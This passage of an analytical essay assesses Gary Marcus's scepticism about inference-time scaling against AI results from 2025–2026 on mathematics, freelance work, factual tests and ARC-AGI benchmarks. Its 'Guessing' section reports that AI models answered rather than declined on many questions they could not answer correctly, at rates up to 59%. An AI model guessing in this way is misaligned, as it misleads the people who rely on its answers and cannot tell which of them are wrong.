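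His point about human guidance is right for the Riemann proof but not for other results from the same weeks. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers later helped improve the presentation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all of OpenAI's 377 results came from a simple prompt. Anthropic also reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and after about 60 subagents had worked for a day and a half, it had a new lower bound related to the problem. The subagents tested their ideas numerically and refereed one another, so the search relied partly on imperfect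 checks.

"No human input" has a narrow meaning here, since people built the model. The 14 million tokens were for one success and don't include any the model used on problems it couldn't solve. Still, it is hard to argue that a model needs an expert's guidance to make a major discovery when one of the year's biggest came without it.

Marcus also complained that the Riemann proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant". Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check. People may still not understand a shorter proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does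 not prove.

The Deep Blue comparison is weaker than the rest of his reply. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models behind these proofs come from families that also write software and answer medical questions. "Brute force" reasonably describes 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, but it fits the 3-SAT algorithm less well. Its 14 million tokens are about a quarter of what o3 used on each coloured-grid puzzle in its 1,024-sample run.

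Marcus can fairly claim to have predicted the pattern, given his guess about closed domains in November 2024. But inference-time compute could help more with mathematics than with other things and still help a lot with both. In a low-confidence forecast for 2025, Marcus went further and suggested that models like o1 might be only a little better than GPT-4 outside the fields with good synthetic data.

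### Work that people judge

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ran an early test of that stronger idea. In February 2025 Marcus had published a set of mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, and Todd gave similar requests to o1. GPT-4o had left states out of a table of US states with their populations, areas and incomes, but o1 listed all 50. It also added a population density column and counted the vowels in the states' names, though Marcus had asked about Canadian provinces instead. Todd found none of the errors Marcus had reported, but he assumed some of the data was still wrong.

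This was one person's quick trial, and anyone with an atlas could check most of the answers. But no verifier was running when o1 replied, so the benefit of its training carried over to an ordinary clerical task. Todd also agreed with Marcus that agents did not yet work well and that scaling would eventually run out.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), is a much harder test of ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

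On this measure, Marcus's pessimism about open-ended work looks reasonable as a forecast for 2025 but not for a year later, even though the best agent still fell short of the professional on most projects. The figures can't show how much of the rise came from inference-time compute, because developers also changed the models, their training and their tools during that year.

McFadyen and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking time by giving the same model different amounts of it. Extra time stopped helping far sooner on medical conversations than on mathematics or command-line tasks. That fits Marcus's prediction well, although a single medical test can't represent every task that people judge. New generations of models seem to improve across most kinds of work, while the benefit of letting a given model think longer is more concentrated in tasks whose answers can be checked.

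### Guessing

Marcus also argued that running a language model for longer would not stop it from making things up. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that lets models decline to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

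These rates leave out the questions a model gets right. A model that answered 70% of the test correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 18% of all questions. That is still a lot for a customer who can't tell which answers are wrong.

The two models with the highest rates were run at maximum effort, so plenty of thinking time evidently doesn't eliminate guessing. More thinking might still reduce guessing or increase it, but testing this would require results for one model at several effort settings, and these figures give only one setting per model. The differences between companies' models suggest that training has a large influence.

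They also count against the reason Marcus gave in 2024, that language models are "inherently blind to factuality". Gemini 4 Argon declined to answer 96% of the questions it could not get right. Unless it also declined nearly all the questions it could have answered, it had some ability to distinguish the two kinds.

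## Has it brought language models closer to general intelligence?

Marcus responded to the o3 demonstration by saying that passing Chollet's test might be necessary for AGI but was not sufficient. A system that passes could still be something narrower that happens to be good at the test. Chollet agreed. In the ARC Prize post on o3's score, he called the result a genuine breakthrough, but he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

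Passing a test is still evidence of general intelligence, and the evidence is stronger when fewer narrow systems could pass. Chollet proposed a more demanding sign of AGI, which is that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize has since released two more tests based on that idea, and reasoning models failed both badly at first.

### ARC-AGI-2

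ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids of the first test, but its puzzles may combine several rules or require the solver to treat a shape as a symbol. Before its release, Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch in March that ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in the single digits. At least two people had solved each task.

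A month later, ARC Prize tested the released version of o3, which scored 2.9% at medium effort and cost $2.52 per task. This didn't directly test Chollet's forecast, which was about the more powerful December preview. But a model family that people had just hailed as AGI solved almost none of a harder version of the same puzzles, and Marcus's doubts looked well founded at that point.

*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% in December 2025, at $15.72 per puzzle. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* later reported that GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per puzzle. It narrowly beat Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which cost $13.62. GPT-5.5 also cost less per puzzle than o3, which had failed nearly all of them, so a bigger budget per puzzle can't explain its higher score.

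But much narrower systems also learned to do these puzzles. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest for programs that work offline on limited hardware. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 winner scored 24% at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

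That last program did better than o3, though on a different set of puzzles, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. So a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of generality by itself. It is stronger evidence for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI built for many other purposes, than for a contest entry, but weaker than the launch results seemed to suggest.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small, hand-made games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

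GPT-5.5, which had done well on ARC-AGI-2, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings and reasoning traces to explain the low scores. Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule it could use to plan. Opus identified that one action rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but didn't work out that it should rotate the bucket before dipping it. Models also mistook new games for old ones such as Breakout. Sometimes they won a level by luck and applied a wrong theory to the next.

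These look like the failures on unfamiliar cases that Marcus had described for decades, but they didn't last long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by the end of July, up from a previous record of 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra, OpenAI's new model. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

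The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses it when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at several levels of reasoning effort:

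| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

More effort cost less because a model that thinks harder before each move wastes fewer moves, and the bill is roughly the number of moves multiplied by the cost of each. If the model thinks twice as long per move but needs only a quarter as many moves, the bill halves. Marcus had written in 2024 that inference-time compute was expensive "by definition". That is true of a single reply, but not of a long task in which thinking can save work.

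The gains in the standard harness did shrink, from 16 points between medium and high effort to about three between extra high and maximum. The effort settings aren't equal steps in compute, so this isn't a proper scaling curve. With the adapter, scores were already close to 100%, so extra effort could add almost nothing.

Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) credits the higher score to the harness software. The harness certainly matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could keep and compress its reasoning. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

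Still, "not the model" goes too far. Astra doubled Opus 5's record without the adapter, and the adapter contains no solutions to the games but stops the model from losing its own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's rule that a harness made for the benchmark is off limits, but general settings that every customer can use are acceptable. That seems sensible, since a person playing the games would also remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

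The December results show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, 81.2%.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra came close to that within these games. It is much further away in paid work, since it fell short of the professional standard on most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the ARC-AGI result "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. The freelance score supports him, although agents had improved quickly on those projects too.

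ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, of the ability to invent new ideas, which is hard for most people too. If ARC Prize can't find another large set of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, Chollet's sign of AGI will be nearer than Marcus's position suggests.

### Apple's puzzles

Marcus's favourite evidence for a deeper limit was *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

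On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens on reasoning, even though they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

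In a post titled "A knockout blow for LLMs?", Marcus treated the study as support for his old argument that neural networks fail outside the range of their training data. The study also bears directly on inference-time compute, because extra thinking moved the point of failure without removing it.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author. Lawsen objected that the longer solutions ran into output limits, and that models sometimes stopped on purpose after noting that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it correctly. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs of travellers cannot all cross in a boat that holds three. Apple had marked models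 wrong for failing to solve them.

The impossible puzzles were a plain mistake, but they don't explain the whole collapse. Models also failed at river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. Marcus pointed out in a follow-up that they also had trouble with the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Its 255-move solution can be written out in a few thousand tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke and acknowledged errors in it.

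Apple did find a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which were unreliable at carrying out a long, simple procedure by hand. It is less clear whether this is a weakness in reasoning, since most people would also slip somewhere in 255 moves, and a programmer would write code instead, which is what Lawsen asked for. Marcus answered that computers ought to be better than people at this, and that a model that writes code is already a hybrid of the kind he had been recommending. The study was a poor guide to the limits of later systems, which found major mathematical proofs the following year.

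### What else changed

Later models had other improvements besides extra thinking time. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2's gains to improvements "across the board, including in pretraining". Reviewing its 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) stressed refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, gets feedback and revises it. The Astra scores show how much a harness can raise results. If inference-time compute accounted for only a small part of the progress, the progress is weak evidence of whether Marcus was right to doubt inference-time scaling.

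Ord thinks inference scaling accounts for a large part of recent AI gains. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, a 2025 essay, Ord separated two effects of training a model to reason. The model may reason better at the same length, and it may also become able to use a much longer chain of thought. Ord compared Anthropic's models with and without extended thinking on mathematics and science tests, and found that most of the improvement came with the longer chains. This matters for cost because a company pays for training once but pays for long chains every time someone uses the model.

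The comparison is informative about those models, but it can't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of longer chains of thought. A longer chain helps only because training has taught the model how to use it, so the two effects multiply, and the share of the improvement credited to each depends on which is removed first. Outsiders also can't see what else a company changed between versions. An experiment could settle the matter by training the same base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and testing each version at many chain lengths. Companies can run this experiment, but the public comparisons of their flagship models don't include it.

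The extra compute also doesn't have to be permanent. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep the attempts that succeed, and train a new model on them. The new model may then reach the answer in fewer steps. DeepSeek did something close to this in January 2025, when it used R1's written reasoning to train much smaller models. The number of tokens OpenAI's models needed for the same FrontierMath score also fell, which is consistent with this. A gain that first comes from inference-time compute can therefore end up in the trained model, where it would count as a gain from training in a later comparison.

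### Marcus's neurosymbolic reading

Marcus instead attributes the progress to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic methods such as logic, code or proof checkers. He has recommended this approach for years. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, published in July 2025, he argued that these models did best when they could write and run code, and that a code interpreter is a symbolic system. He has since made the same argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which surrounds a language model with conventional software. When ARC Prize reported that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact logical shorthand, Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

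There is good evidence that combining neural and symbolic methods helps. Case and Danger combined their purely symbolic program with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, and report that the two together did better than either alone. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the 2026 contest's paper prize, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. Lean played a similar role in mathematics.

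But the label is too broad. Chollet had already used a narrower definition in the ARC Prize post of December 2024. He thought that o3 searched through possible programs, but stressed that these were instructions in ordinary language for the model itself to follow, "rather than executable symbolic programs". By that standard, the version of o3 he was describing was not a symbolic system. The version released in April 2025 could run code, so Marcus's description fits it better.

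If any model that can call a calculator or run Python counts as neurosymbolic, then nearly every serious AI product does, and no success by such a product could count against Marcus. In 2024 he claimed that the gains from more computation at answer time would run out and would not be enough, not that language models would do well once they had access to a computer. Marcus can reply that he was asking for hybrids long before o3, which is true, and that companies have moved in his direction. That supports his advice about how to build AI, but not his forecast about how far the companies' approach would go, since giving models tools was part of that approach.

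Astra is the hardest case to classify. ARC Prize describes a model that developed its own shorthand, and that description doesn't require a separate symbolic component. If a neural network learned through training to write and use its own symbolic rules, Marcus was right that symbols matter, and others were right that more training and computation would produce them. Marcus complains that OpenAI has told the public little about how the system works, so nobody outside the company can be sure.

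### Progress since o1

A single benchmark can mislead because developers may tune their models to it, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which lets it compare models that took different tests on one scale. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

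In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Its estimate in September 2026 was similar, at about 14 points a year since September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. On this measure, progress after o1 was nearly twice as fast as in the years before.

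The estimated turning point came five months before o1's release, so the timing doesn't prove that o1 was the cause. The index also consists largely of tests that can be marked automatically, so it is least informative about the open-ended work where Marcus expected trouble. A steady rise per year is also compatible with shrinking returns per unit of compute, because companies were using far more compute each year.
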